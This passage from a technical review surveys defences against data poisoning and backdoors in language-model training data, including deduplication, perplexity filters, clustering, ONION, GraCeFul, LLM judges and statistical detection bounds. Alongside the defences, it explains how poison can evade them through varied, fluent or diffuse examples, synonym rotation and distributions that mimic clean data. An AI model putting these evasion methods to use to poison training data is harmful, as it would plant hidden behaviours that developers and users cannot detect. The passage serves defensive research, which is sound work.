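| TPR | Poisoned documents needed to leave 250 | Share of 300 million | Web pages to try |
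|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 0.00008% | 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 0.0008% | 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.008% | 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.08% | 190 million |

An attacker with an automated posting tool might be able to offset a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% by posting ten times as many poisoned documents. At 99.9%, the attacker would have to post a thousand times as many, and website owners would probably notice. Grouping methods would also detect a larger attack more easily. But a larger corpus helps the attacker, because the same detector would discard more clean documents to catch the same amount of poison.

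### Near-duplicate removal

Most pipelines look for near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. It splits a document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, applies a hash function that turns each run into a number, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their similarity s, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. The pipeline repeats this with many hash functions. If it uses 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates when all eight numbers match in any group, the chance of a match is

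1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is over 99.9% for documents with a similarity of 0.9, 77% at 0.75 and only 5% at 0.5.

The method would reduce the 300 near-identical airline confirmations to one or a few copies, so it is a good defence against poison that works by repetition. In Zhang and colleagues' study, removing duplicates reduced 179 captures from the home-made tarpit to 55 documents. The method would probably also remove many of the Pravda network's copied articles, but not their translations, which share almost no runs of words with the originals.

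Deduplication is much less effective against poison that varies. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents had different openings and different random tokens, so any two shared little besides the trigger. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and all 14 documents captured from it were distinct. A repeated comment can also go undetected if the pages around it differ. If two 600-word pages have only a 37-word comment in common, their similarity is about 0.03. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents had no effect on how many of their comments survived.

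### Perplexity

A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and calculates

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)]

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 30 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The filter discards documents whose perplexity is above a threshold.

Such a filter would almost certainly catch the poison that Souly and colleagues used. No model can predict their gibberish, which consists of random draws from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a whole document would have a perplexity in the tens of thousands. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore applies to documents that a simple filter could remove. No one has yet shown how many fluent documents an attacker would need for a comparable backdoor.

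Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity with DistilGPT2, a small model. After they removed the HTML tags, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed the filter. Nepenthes text makes sense for a few words at a time but not as a whole. Poison Fountain's text is fluent, and its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. A filter that discards high-perplexity text would therefore be more likely to remove ordinary web pages than Poison Fountain's text.

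A perplexity filter can also miss short triggers, because perplexity is based on an average over all the tokens in a page. Adding 20 random tokens to a page of 980 ordinary ones would raise its perplexity only from 30 to about 36. In a test on film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the filter's rejection rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for poisoned reviews than for clean ones. None of the three text pipelines that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed includes a perplexity filter.

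### Quality rules and classifiers

Pipelines also use quality classifiers and fixed rules, such as requiring most words to contain a letter. The classifiers are models trained on examples of good and ordinary text to score each document, and they can catch poison with strange wording. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poison that was optimised for its effect on the model, not to look natural, and an NVIDIA quality classifier rated all of it as low quality.

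Fluent poison can do better than real text. The classifier used for the DCLM corpus put 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Used alone, it would make the poison rate among English pages almost four times as high. In practice, pipelines combine several filters, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much text survived all of them:

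| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The rule about letters caused 97% of FineWeb's and DCLM's removals of Poison Fountain text, because most of that text looks like technical documentation. Its low survival rates are therefore not evidence that these pipelines detect its errors, and FineWeb removed real documentation even more often. Small formatting changes also had large effects. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the home-made tarpit, 91.9% of its nonsense pages survived FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4% survived when the paragraphs had no punctuation at the end.

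The results for code are worse. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. As a poison detector, they would have a TPR of 6.4% and an FPR of 5.0%, barely better than deleting files at random. Human reviewers found errors in two-thirds of a sample of the poisoned code. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published attacks, and in every comparison the survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

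Checking whether a document is correct would address the problem more directly but is difficult to automate. In a test of six language models on finding errors in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with human judgements ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in a cleaner style, which can remove poison without detecting it. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, only 1.2% of documents still had both the trigger and the random characters that followed it. In poison designed to make a model answer harmful requests, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Rewriting is therefore promising against backdoors that depend on an unusual string. It was much less effective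 against false or biased claims in ordinary prose, 65% of which survived.

### Clustering the whole corpus

The filters above examine documents one at a time or in similar pairs. A developer could instead cluster all the documents by their embeddings, which represent each document's overall content. This might find fluent documents that make the same claim in different words, which MinHash would miss. Neither Graf and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested embedding clusters, so their results don't show how much poison this would catch in a pretraining corpus.

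The computation is feasible. Storing 768-number embeddings for 300 million documents would take about 460 gigabytes at two bytes per number. One round of EM with 10,000 components would take a few minutes on a graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations per second, if the card ran at full speed. Computing the embeddings would take longer, perhaps a week on the same card with a small embedding model.

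Finding a group of 250 documents is harder. With 10,000 components, the average component contains 30,000 documents. If EM starts from 10,000 randomly chosen documents, the chance that any of them is poisoned is less than 1%. Without a starting point nearby, the poison will probably end up inside a much larger component. The developer would need about 1.2 million components to expect one starting point among the poisoned documents. Each round would then take about three hours, and using BIC to choose the number of components would mean fitting many such mixtures.

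The BIC penalty might not be the main obstacle. If the features are independent within each component, an extra component costs about 15,000 nats, or 60 per poisoned document, and a compact group could improve the fit by more than that. But so could every other compact group of a few hundred documents, and the web is full of them:

- **Boilerplate**, such as cookie notices, software licences and product pages from one shop, repeats the same wording, so its embeddings are very close together.
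- **Code** has its own keywords and punctuation, and each programming language or widely copied library may form a separate group.
- **Rare dialects** have spellings and words that set them apart from the standard language, and the few websites that use them often cover similar subjects.

A mixture model that fits the corpus well should give these groups their own components. Without class labels, a reviewer would have to tell them apart from poison. At one minute for each of 1.2 million components, the review would take 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. Deleting all the small, compact components would be much quicker, but it could remove most of the text in some dialects. Speakers of less common languages would then lose legitimate text and also be more exposed to poisoning, since Graf and colleagues warn that attackers can more easily fill a large share of the available text in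 those languages.

Knowing where a document came from could narrow the search. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the rest of a page and comparing successive snapshots to see what outsiders have added. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public posts in which people disclose the addresses of their poisoning tools. They used such posts to find the three sites whose output had reached Common Crawl. A compact group of documents would be more suspicious if they all came from recent comments on unrelated sites, but neither study tested grouping and source information together.

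## Screening fine-tuning data for language models

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of the behaviour they want. Most examples pair an instruction with a suitable response. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand pairs, so a developer can use methods that would be impractical on a web corpus, such as computing a gradient for every example or reading everything. At one minute per pair, one person could read 5,000 pairs in about two working weeks. The same person would need about five months to read Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 pairs.

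The small size also makes false alarms less of a problem. Suppose a set has 5,000 clean pairs and 100 poisoned ones, and a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 90 poisoned pairs and 50 clean ones, so its precision is 64%. At the same rates, precision was under 0.01% in the web corpus with 250 poisoned documents.

One person can more easily supply a large share of a fine-tuning set when the set is small. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations typically get instruction data from crowd workers and open-source contributors, and that this data is difficult to vet. Others buy prompt-response pairs from vendors or save their users' conversations with a chatbot. The pairs usually cover many tasks and have no class labels, so most defences designed for image classifiers do not apply directly.

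### Word-frequency ratios

Some fine-tuning tasks do have classes. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) fine-tuned a small model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker added a word such as "Seriously" to some of the positive reviews and left their labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify negative reviews containing that word as positive.

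The defence counts how often each word w occurs in each class, ignoring very common words such as "and", and computes

log ratio = log [P(w | suspected class) ÷ P(w | other classes)]

The other classes serve as the reference set. The defender takes the words with the highest ratios, perhaps the top 100, and inserts each one into training examples from the other classes. A word that changes most of the fine-tuned model's answers is probably a trigger. The defender repeats the procedure for each class, because any of them could be the target.

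With the trigger in 5% of the positive reviews, "seriously" had the highest ratio of any word, at 2.71, and the next highest was 2.34. If these are natural logarithms, "seriously" was about 15 times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and the next word about 10 times. At poison rates of 1% and 3%, the trigger's ratio was still more than two standard deviations above the average. That alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because about 2% of ordinary words would also pass this threshold if the ratios followed a Gaussian, and words of praise naturally have high ratios.

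The second step is more decisive. Inserting "seriously" into the negative training reviews made the poisoned model classify 91% of them as positive, compared with 0.1% for a model fine-tuned on clean data. The other high-ranking words had much less effect.

Mislabelled poison is harder to find this way because the attacker needs less of it. In one test by Raghuram and colleagues, 20 mislabelled reviews were enough for a 100% attack success rate. A trigger that occurs 20 times barely changes the word counts, so the defender has to lower the threshold and test many more words.

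Open-ended tasks have no classes, so the defender would need an outside reference set, such as an older collection of trusted pairs. Every word specific to the new task would then have a high ratio too. Testing the candidate words would also be harder, since the defender wouldn't know what change in the model's responses to look for.

### Deleting one word at a time

ONION, a method from 2021, looks for words that don't fit their context. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) gives its formula:

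score of word i = perplexity of the text − perplexity of the text without word i

ONION computes perplexities with GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean text. ONION is meant to clean the inputs of an already trained model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) adapts it to score whole examples, treating a text as suspicious if deleting one of its words changes the perplexity a lot. A defender could use this version to screen training data.

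Suppose a 20-token instruction contains the meaningless token "cf". GPT-2 gives the other tokens a typical probability of 1/40 and "cf" a probability of 1/100,000. The perplexity is about 59 with "cf" and 40 without it, so the token's score, which is the drop in perplexity when it is removed, is about 19. In a 300-token text with the same probabilities, the score is only about 1. A threshold that works for short instructions may therefore miss the same trigger in a long one.

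Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested ONION on two instruction-tuned models. They had poisoned 20% of the Alpaca pairs to make the models respond rudely to a trigger. They applied ONION to the instructions given to the trained models, so the results are only indirect evidence about screening training data. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2 7B, ONION | Qwen3 8B, no defence | Qwen3 8B, ONION |
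|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5% | 29.4% | 48.6% | 33.5% |
| A fixed sentence about a film | 96.3% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| The writing style of GPT-4o | 83.5% | 53.7% | 60.6% | 31.8% |

ONION did little against the fixed sentence, probably because each word in the sentence fits its context. In a second version of the attack, the trigger made the models refuse to answer. In this version, Qwen3's attack success rate rose with ONION for three of the four triggers, perhaps because some instructions no longer made sense after ONION removed words.

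When the poison is fluent, a filter that scores the whole text by perplexity can discard clean examples and keep the poisoned ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poisoned training data that also raises a model's score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to use it. The poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones on all three tasks, including 59 versus 233 for tweets. Discarding the inputs with the highest perplexity, at a false positive rate of up to 5%, caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in pairs from a malicious vendor, where the average perplexity was 7.8 for poisoned responses and 14.1 for benign ones.

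The BenchDoor study also ranked the examples by a partly fine-tuned model's loss on their responses. When high loss was treated as the sign of poison, the AUC was 2.9% on one task and zero on the others. A filter that discarded low-loss examples would therefore have removed nearly all of this poison. But, as with images, the defender has to know in advance which end of the ranking to discard.

### Clustering hidden states and gradients

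CUBE resembles activation clustering but doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. The defender fine-tunes the model on the untrusted data and records its last hidden state for each example. A density-based algorithm then forms groups where many of these hidden states lie close together. CUBE keeps the largest group and discards the others, on the assumption that most of the data is clean.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, compared CUBE with their own method, GraCeFul, which clusters gradients instead:

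1. For each training pair, compute the gradient of the model's output layer, which converts hidden states into probabilities for the next token.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites this table of numbers as a sum of waves, and keep only the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result.
3. Reduce what remains to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.
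4. Split the examples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and discard the smaller one.

For Llama 2 7B, the gradient in step 1 has about 131 million entries, and step 2 reduces that to about two million. GraCeFul doesn't need to fine-tune the model first. On one data set it took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for ordinary fine-tuning.

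Wu and colleagues report the results as recall and F1, which combines recall with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is 100% only if a detector flags every poisoned example and nothing else, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. Flagging a random 2% of a set in which 2% of the examples are poisoned gives an F1 of about 2%.

The tests used four question-and-answer datasets, three kinds of inserted trigger and a poison rate of 10%. The ranges cover the three triggers.

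| Data | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 40–50% | 87–89% | 93–94% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 36–39% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 100% | 25–70% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
| CoQA | 100% | 31–34% | 99.6–100% | 99.8–100% |

CUBE found all the poison but also discarded a lot of clean data. Its F1 scores imply a precision between 14% and 54% and a false positive rate between about 10% and 66%. Wu and colleagues found that the clean hidden states formed separate groups, so a method that keeps one group discards the rest. On WebQA, the model's accuracy fell by about 8 or 9 percentage points. GraCeFul reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 12 tests and usually had little effect on accuracy.

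The choice of clustering algorithm made almost no difference, as two alternatives to hierarchical clustering also reduced attack success to zero. The choice of gradient did matter, because the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time when Wu and colleagues used a gradient from the model's first attention layer.

The attack was a favourable one for this method. Every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence, telling the reader to click on a link. In the output layer, the part of the gradient that belongs to token w is

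Σ [p(w) − y(w)] h

The sum runs over the positions in the response. At each position, p(w) is the probability the model gives to w, y(w) is one if w is the correct token and zero otherwise, and h is the hidden state. When the model gives low probability to the tokens of a sentence, those tokens produce large terms, and here the tokens were the same in every poisoned pair. Answers to trivia questions are short, so the added sentence probably made up most of the response. Poisoned pairs with varied responses would not share these terms.

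Like other methods that always make two groups, GraCeFul would also discard some of the data even if none was poisoned.

### A test with ordinary mathematics questions

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested text detectors on poison that contains no strange string or fixed response. The attacker contributes to a company's fine-tuning set and wants the finished model to reveal other contributors' questions. In each poisoned pair, the instruction is a request for a question on some topic, such as quadratic equations, and the response is an ordinary mathematics question. These pairs teach the model to reproduce training questions on request. In one model, 100 such pairs among 5,140 raised the share of other contributors' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

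They tried three anomaly detectors designed for text:

- CVDD (context vector data description) learns several vectors that describe the themes of normal text. A text's score depends on how far its own representations lie from those vectors.
- DATE replaces some of the words in each text and trains a network to recognise which ones changed. Text on which the network does badly counts as unusual.
- SIK (simplified isolation kernel) converts a text's embedding into a long list that is mostly zeros, based on which regions of the data the text falls into, and looks for texts in sparse regions.

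Furukawa and Oprea applied each detector to the instructions alone, the responses alone and the complete pairs. They first removed duplicate texts, then set each detector to flag 2% of what remained. This was the true poison rate, which gave the detectors an advantage. They also asked a language model to judge each complete pair.

| Method | Part examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
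| CVDD | Instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVDD | Response | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instruction | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| DATE | Response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DATE | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | Instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | Response | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| SIK | Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Five of the nine anomaly-detector settings found no poison, and SIK's best result only matched random flagging. CVDD run on the responses did best but still missed about three-fifths of the poison.

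The 100 poisoned pairs used only five different instructions, about 20 times each, so removing duplicate instructions left five poisoned texts to find. DATE's recall of 0.4 on instructions is consistent with finding two of them among about 100 flagged texts. If the defender then removed every pair with a flagged instruction, that would remove about 40 poisoned pairs and perhaps 100 clean ones, for an F1 of about 0.33 instead of 0.038.

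Removing duplicates also hid the most obvious sign of the attack. Counting repeated instructions might have found all 100 pairs. However, an attacker could avoid detection by using a wider variety of instructions, with little loss of effectiveness. In Furukawa and Oprea's preliminary test on a smaller model, the share of questions recovered was 1.36% with five different instructions and 1.25% with 20.

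The anomaly detectors fail because each half of a poisoned pair is ordinary text. The attacker took the responses from the same collection of mathematics questions as the clean data, so their vocabulary, length and difficulty are typical. A clean example with an odd subject or a very long solution is more likely to stand out. A poisoned pair is unusual because it has a question where the answer should be, and a score for unusual text measures this only indirectly. CVDD may have done better on responses because questions differ somewhat from worked solutions.

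A more direct test would use the idea behind the BIC defence. The defender could fit one mixture to the instructions and another to the responses, then look for responses that fit the instruction mixture better than the response mixture. This should suit the attack, since the poisoned responses are typical instructions. Furukawa and Oprea did not try this test, and it would also flag legitimate examples that teach a model to write exam questions.

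#### Language-model judges

A judge can in principle consider how the request and response in a pair relate. Furukawa and Oprea prompted their judge to check whether each pair served the intended task of solving mathematical or coding problems, whether the response addressed the request, and whether the pair raised concerns about safety, privacy or attempts to get round safeguards. Pairs consisting only of a request for a question arguably fail the first check, but the judge accepted nearly all of them.

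The judge flagged 4.1% of the poisoned pairs. Its precision implies that it also flagged about 4.6% of the clean pairs, so it did no better than chance. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told the judge to keep any pair that didn't clearly break a rule. The judge also saw one pair at a time, so it could not detect that the same request recurred across pairs. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests a judge that first looks for suspicious themes in a sample of up to 1,000 examples, then filters the whole set for them.

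### Ten poems among a thousand examples

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, studied poison with a more visible pattern. They fine-tuned 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 benign pairs (50 from each of 20 tasks) and ten poisoned pairs from another task. In the main experiments, that task was writing a poem from a title, and the poisoned poems mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as Guatemala or the year 1997. The request for a poem is the attack's only trigger.

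They tried 16 versions of the attack on each model. Eleven of the 12 models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, included the planted content in more than 70% of new poems. The highest rate was 91.5%, and the average over all models and versions was 38.8%. The content appeared in only about 0.5% of responses to other tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate by type of poison.

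| Planted content | One mention per poem | Five mentions per poem |
|---|---|---|
| The same word or name every time | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any member of a category, such as years | 21.1% | 50.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the task and the training method. Average success was 22.0% and 12.3% on two story-writing tasks. The main experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. In a comparison on three models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with training all the parameters. Training all the parameters also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain part of the difference.

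The design of Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that the poisoned pairs can be distinguished from benign ones, although the paper calls them indistinguishable. The ten poems are the only training examples for their task, so their embeddings probably lie close together and away from the other 1,000 pairs. In the fixed version, the planted word is also in capitals. The word appears five times in each poem, or 50 times in total, and hardly ever elsewhere, so a word-frequency ratio would probably detect it.

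Whether a mixture model would isolate the poems depends on how much the defender compresses the embeddings. With embeddings of 768 independent features, an extra Gaussian component adds 1,537 parameters and a BIC penalty of about 5,300 nats. To offset that penalty, each of the ten poems would have to improve the fit by about 530 nats. If the poems were spread as widely as the component they would otherwise join, their centre would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations from that component's centre in every feature. If the embeddings were compressed to ten numbers, the penalty would fall to about 7 nats per poem, and a modest separation would be enough.

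Each of the 20 benign tasks probably forms a group too, so finding the poisoned group would not show that it was poison. The poisoned group stands out in this benchmark because it has ten examples instead of 50, but a real fine-tuning set is likely to contain many small tasks. It may also contain clean poems, in which case the poisoned ones would be part of a larger group and only the planted word would distinguish them.

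No one has directly tested any of this yet. *PoisonForge* leaves evaluating defences to future work. In the follow-up, *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues compare models' outputs before and after fine-tuning but do not examine the training data.

### What the poison has to repeat

The successful screens found a feature that recurred in the poisoned examples and was rare in the clean data. This was a single word for Raghuram and colleagues and a whole sentence at the end of every poisoned answer for GraCeFul. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) explicitly relies on repetition. It lists elements that occur often in the training set, tests which ones trigger the suspected behaviour in the model, and removes every example that contains one of those triggers.

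A model can learn from a repeated meaning as well as from a repeated string. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion" and found that replacing "honest" with "sincere" still worked on 99.8% of reviews in one collection. They note that an attacker could therefore rotate synonyms in the training data to split the word counts among them. Similarly, a model can learn to mention a year without any single year being common in the data. In the PoisonForge experiments, ten poisoned poems mentioned seven different years, and the models went on to use an average of 39.

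Rewriting training examples can remove a repeated string but preserve a repeated meaning. In the BenchDoor study, three language models rewrote poisoned exam questions as new training data, and a rare-token trigger disappeared completely. When the trigger was the topic of AI, it survived in at least 99.6% of cases, and the resulting backdoor worked at least 99.6% of the time. A developer who generates training data from existing examples may therefore remove rare-token triggers, which ONION could have found, but keep topic triggers, which it would miss.

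## Poison that is spread thin or matches the clean data

Poison that repeats a meaning gives a detector less to measure than poison that repeats a word. An attacker can go further and make the poison distribution Q almost the same as the clean distribution P, which limits detection even for a defender who knows both distributions exactly.

### The total variation bound

A detector that judges examples singly flags every example in some region A of the possible examples. Its FPR is the probability that a clean example falls in A, written P(A), and its TPR is the corresponding probability for a poisoned example, Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between these probabilities for any region:

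TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they never overlap. It follows that

TPR ≤ FPR + TV(P, Q)

Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, state the same fact in terms of errors. The FPR plus the share of poison missed is at least 1 − TV(P, Q). If Q equals P, the TPR equals the FPR, so the defender does no better than discarding examples at random.

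Suppose each example has one score, and clean and poisoned scores both follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1. The best detector flags every score above a cut-off. For an FPR of 5%, the cut-off is 1.645 above the clean mean, and the TPR is Φ(d − 1.645), where d is how far the poisoned mean lies above the clean mean and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| Separation | Total variation distance | TPR at 5% FPR | Precision with 1% poison |
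|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 16% |

Even at a separation of 3, five of every six flagged examples are clean, and the detector is barely better than chance at a separation of 0.1.

The bound still applies when a defender compares examples with one another. The contamination model assumes that examples are independent, so the defender can use the rest of the data to learn what P and Q look like, but it gives no further information about whether a particular example is poisoned. The bound also applies when the defender uses a network's representation, which cannot create a difference between P and Q, though it can make an existing one much easier to find.

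### Many ways to split the same mixture

A real defender has to learn P and Q from the mixture, which many different pairs of distributions could have produced. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a formula for the alternatives. In the notation of the contamination model, for any δ between 0 and 1 − ε,

(1 − ε)P + εQ = (1 − ε − δ)P + (ε + δ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + δP) ÷ (ε + δ)

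The right-hand side describes a larger amount of poison, some of which looks clean. Both sides are the same distribution, so no amount of data can show which description is true, even if the defender knows P.

Suppose that clean mail is 50% work, 30% personal and 20% newsletters. An attacker supplies 10% of the training set, and this poison is 20% work, 20% personal and 60% newsletters. The full set is then 47% work, 29% personal and 24% newsletters. Work mail is at 0.94 times its clean share, the lowest ratio of the three, so clean mail can make up at most 94% of the set. The defender can therefore conclude only that at least 6% of the set is poison. The other four percentage points can't be distinguished from clean mail because they have the same mix of categories.

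To get a single answer, researchers usually assume that the unknown distribution, here Q, does not itself contain a share of the known one, as *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) describes. The lowest ratio then equals the clean share. An attacker who imitates clean data deliberately breaks this assumption, so a defender should treat the resulting estimate of the poison rate as a minimum.

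In the embedded case, the defender doesn't know P, and the minimum drops to zero. A mixture model usually still gives a definite answer because it restricts every component to a simple shape. That answer depends on the restriction, and the defender needs a further assumption to decide which components are poison.

### Detecting the attack without finding the examples

Detecting that a set contains poison can be much easier than identifying the poisoned examples. Suppose 10,000 of a million examples are poisoned, with a separation of 1. At an FPR of 5%, a detector finds about a quarter of the poison, and 95% of what it flags is clean. But the poison also shifts the set's average score by 0.01, which is ten times the standard error of the average of a million clean scores (0.001). A defender who knew P would therefore be practically certain that the set was poisoned, but would still have little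 idea which examples to remove.

A slightly better test adds up q(x)/p(x) − 1 over all the examples, where q and p are the densities of Q and P. This quantity averages zero on clean data. Its variance on clean data is the chi-square distance between the distributions:

χ² = average over P of [q(x)/p(x) − 1]²

Poison raises the sum by nεχ² on average, and the sum for a clean set has a standard deviation of √(nχ²). The squared ratio of the two measures the evidence:

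evidence = nε²χ²

For two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means d apart, χ² is e^(d²) − 1, which is 1.72 when d is 1. The evidence in the example is 172, which corresponds to 13 standard deviations.

The evidence of poisoning scales with nε², where n is the number of training examples and ε is the fraction that are poisoned. Because ε is squared, a poison rate ten times lower takes a hundred times as much data to detect. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, k, as in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, then nε² equals k²/n, so the evidence shrinks as the training set grows.

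The formula works best when P and Q are close. When they are far apart, χ² becomes enormous and a few extreme examples provide nearly all the evidence. Cai and Wu instead use the Hellinger distance between P and the mixture, which remains reliable even then. They show that for large n, whether the poison can be detected depends on if the squared distance is much larger or much smaller than 1/n.

In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) studied Gaussian data with very few shifted examples. They found a range of separations at which a test can detect that some examples have shifted, but no method can reliably identify them. Suppose 100 examples in a million are poisoned and the separation is 3. A clean set of this size has 3.4 scores above 4.5 on average, and the poisoned set has about ten. The excess of 3.6 standard deviations is good evidence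 of an attack. But about a third of those ten examples are clean, and 93 of the 100 poisoned examples score below 4.5.

Their test, higher criticism, makes this comparison at many cut-offs and uses the largest standardised excess. The defender needs to know P but not the poison rate or the separation. Donoho and Jin prove that, for large n, the test succeeds wherever the best test that uses both of those values would succeed.

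All of these tests need an accurate P, which is hard to get. In the million-example case, the average of a trusted sample of 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01, which is as large as the shift the defender is looking for. A slightly different mix of topics could also move the average by that much.

### Poison in many patterns

A mixture model estimates P from the data, but BIC charges it for every component. Suppose that M poisoned examples fall into m unrelated patterns of equal size, and that a component has k parameters. Separate components for all the patterns lower BIC only if the average poisoned example improves the fit by more than

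m × k × ½ log n ÷ M nats

A training set might contain 100,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, with ten numbers describing each. A Gaussian component with independent features would then have 21 parameters, including its mixing weight, and add a complexity penalty of 121 nats.

| Patterns | Poisoned examples in each | Gain needed per poisoned example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.2 |
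| 100 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 121 |

In the last row, every poisoned example needs its own component, so the mixture model becomes an outlier test with a very high threshold. Smaller groups are also less likely to reach the required gain because their components have smaller mixing weights.

Splitting the poison can also weaken the attack, because a model may not learn a trigger that occurs in only ten examples. Poison is harder to defend against when its examples look different from one another but all train the model toward the same behavior.

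BIC can also miss a single pattern that is common but faint. Suppose half of 50,000 examples are poisoned and differ from the clean ones only by a shift of one standard deviation in one number. Two Gaussians with equal variances fit this data only about 8 nats better than one wider Gaussian. The penalty for the two extra parameters is 11 nats, so BIC would usually select one component.

### Phantom Transfer

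*Phantom Transfer* tests detectors on diffuse poison, in which short, ordinary answers to instructions carry a faint preference for a subject without openly mentioning it. The four subjects were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers fine-tuned models on these answers, then asked each model about 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite…". The attack success rate, the share of replies that named the subject, averaged 51% over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% after training on clean sets.

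The main detectors were a word-frequency ratio and a language-model judge that looked for suspicious themes across the data. The word-frequency screen flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poison, depending on the subject, and 3.6% of a clean set. The judge flagged at most 1.2% of the poison and 7.8% of the clean set. The researchers then gave the screen a clean version of the same data for comparison, and told the judge how the attack worked and which subject it favoured. Even with this information, neither detector flagged more than 5.8% of the poison in any test.

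The judge's low TPR is partly due to the experimental design. The researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to discard any answer in which it detected a preference for the subject, so the test set contained only answers in which it had failed to detect one.

The same screens did well against attacks whose individual examples were more conspicuous. Both found every example containing the odd trigger word "BadMagick", with a false positive rate of zero for word frequencies and 6% for the judge. With full knowledge of the attack, both also found all the examples in a set that taught a model to act like Hitler. In a set about Israeli dishes, the judge found all the poison and word frequencies found none. For each of two other attacks, a GPT-5 judge with the codebook separated 1,035 encoded answers from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake.

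The study also tried methods that look for outliers or groups in the examples' embeddings. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the favoured subject after training on the data each filter kept. The last row is for a classifier trained on labelled poison from the same four attacks.

| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 60% |
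| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
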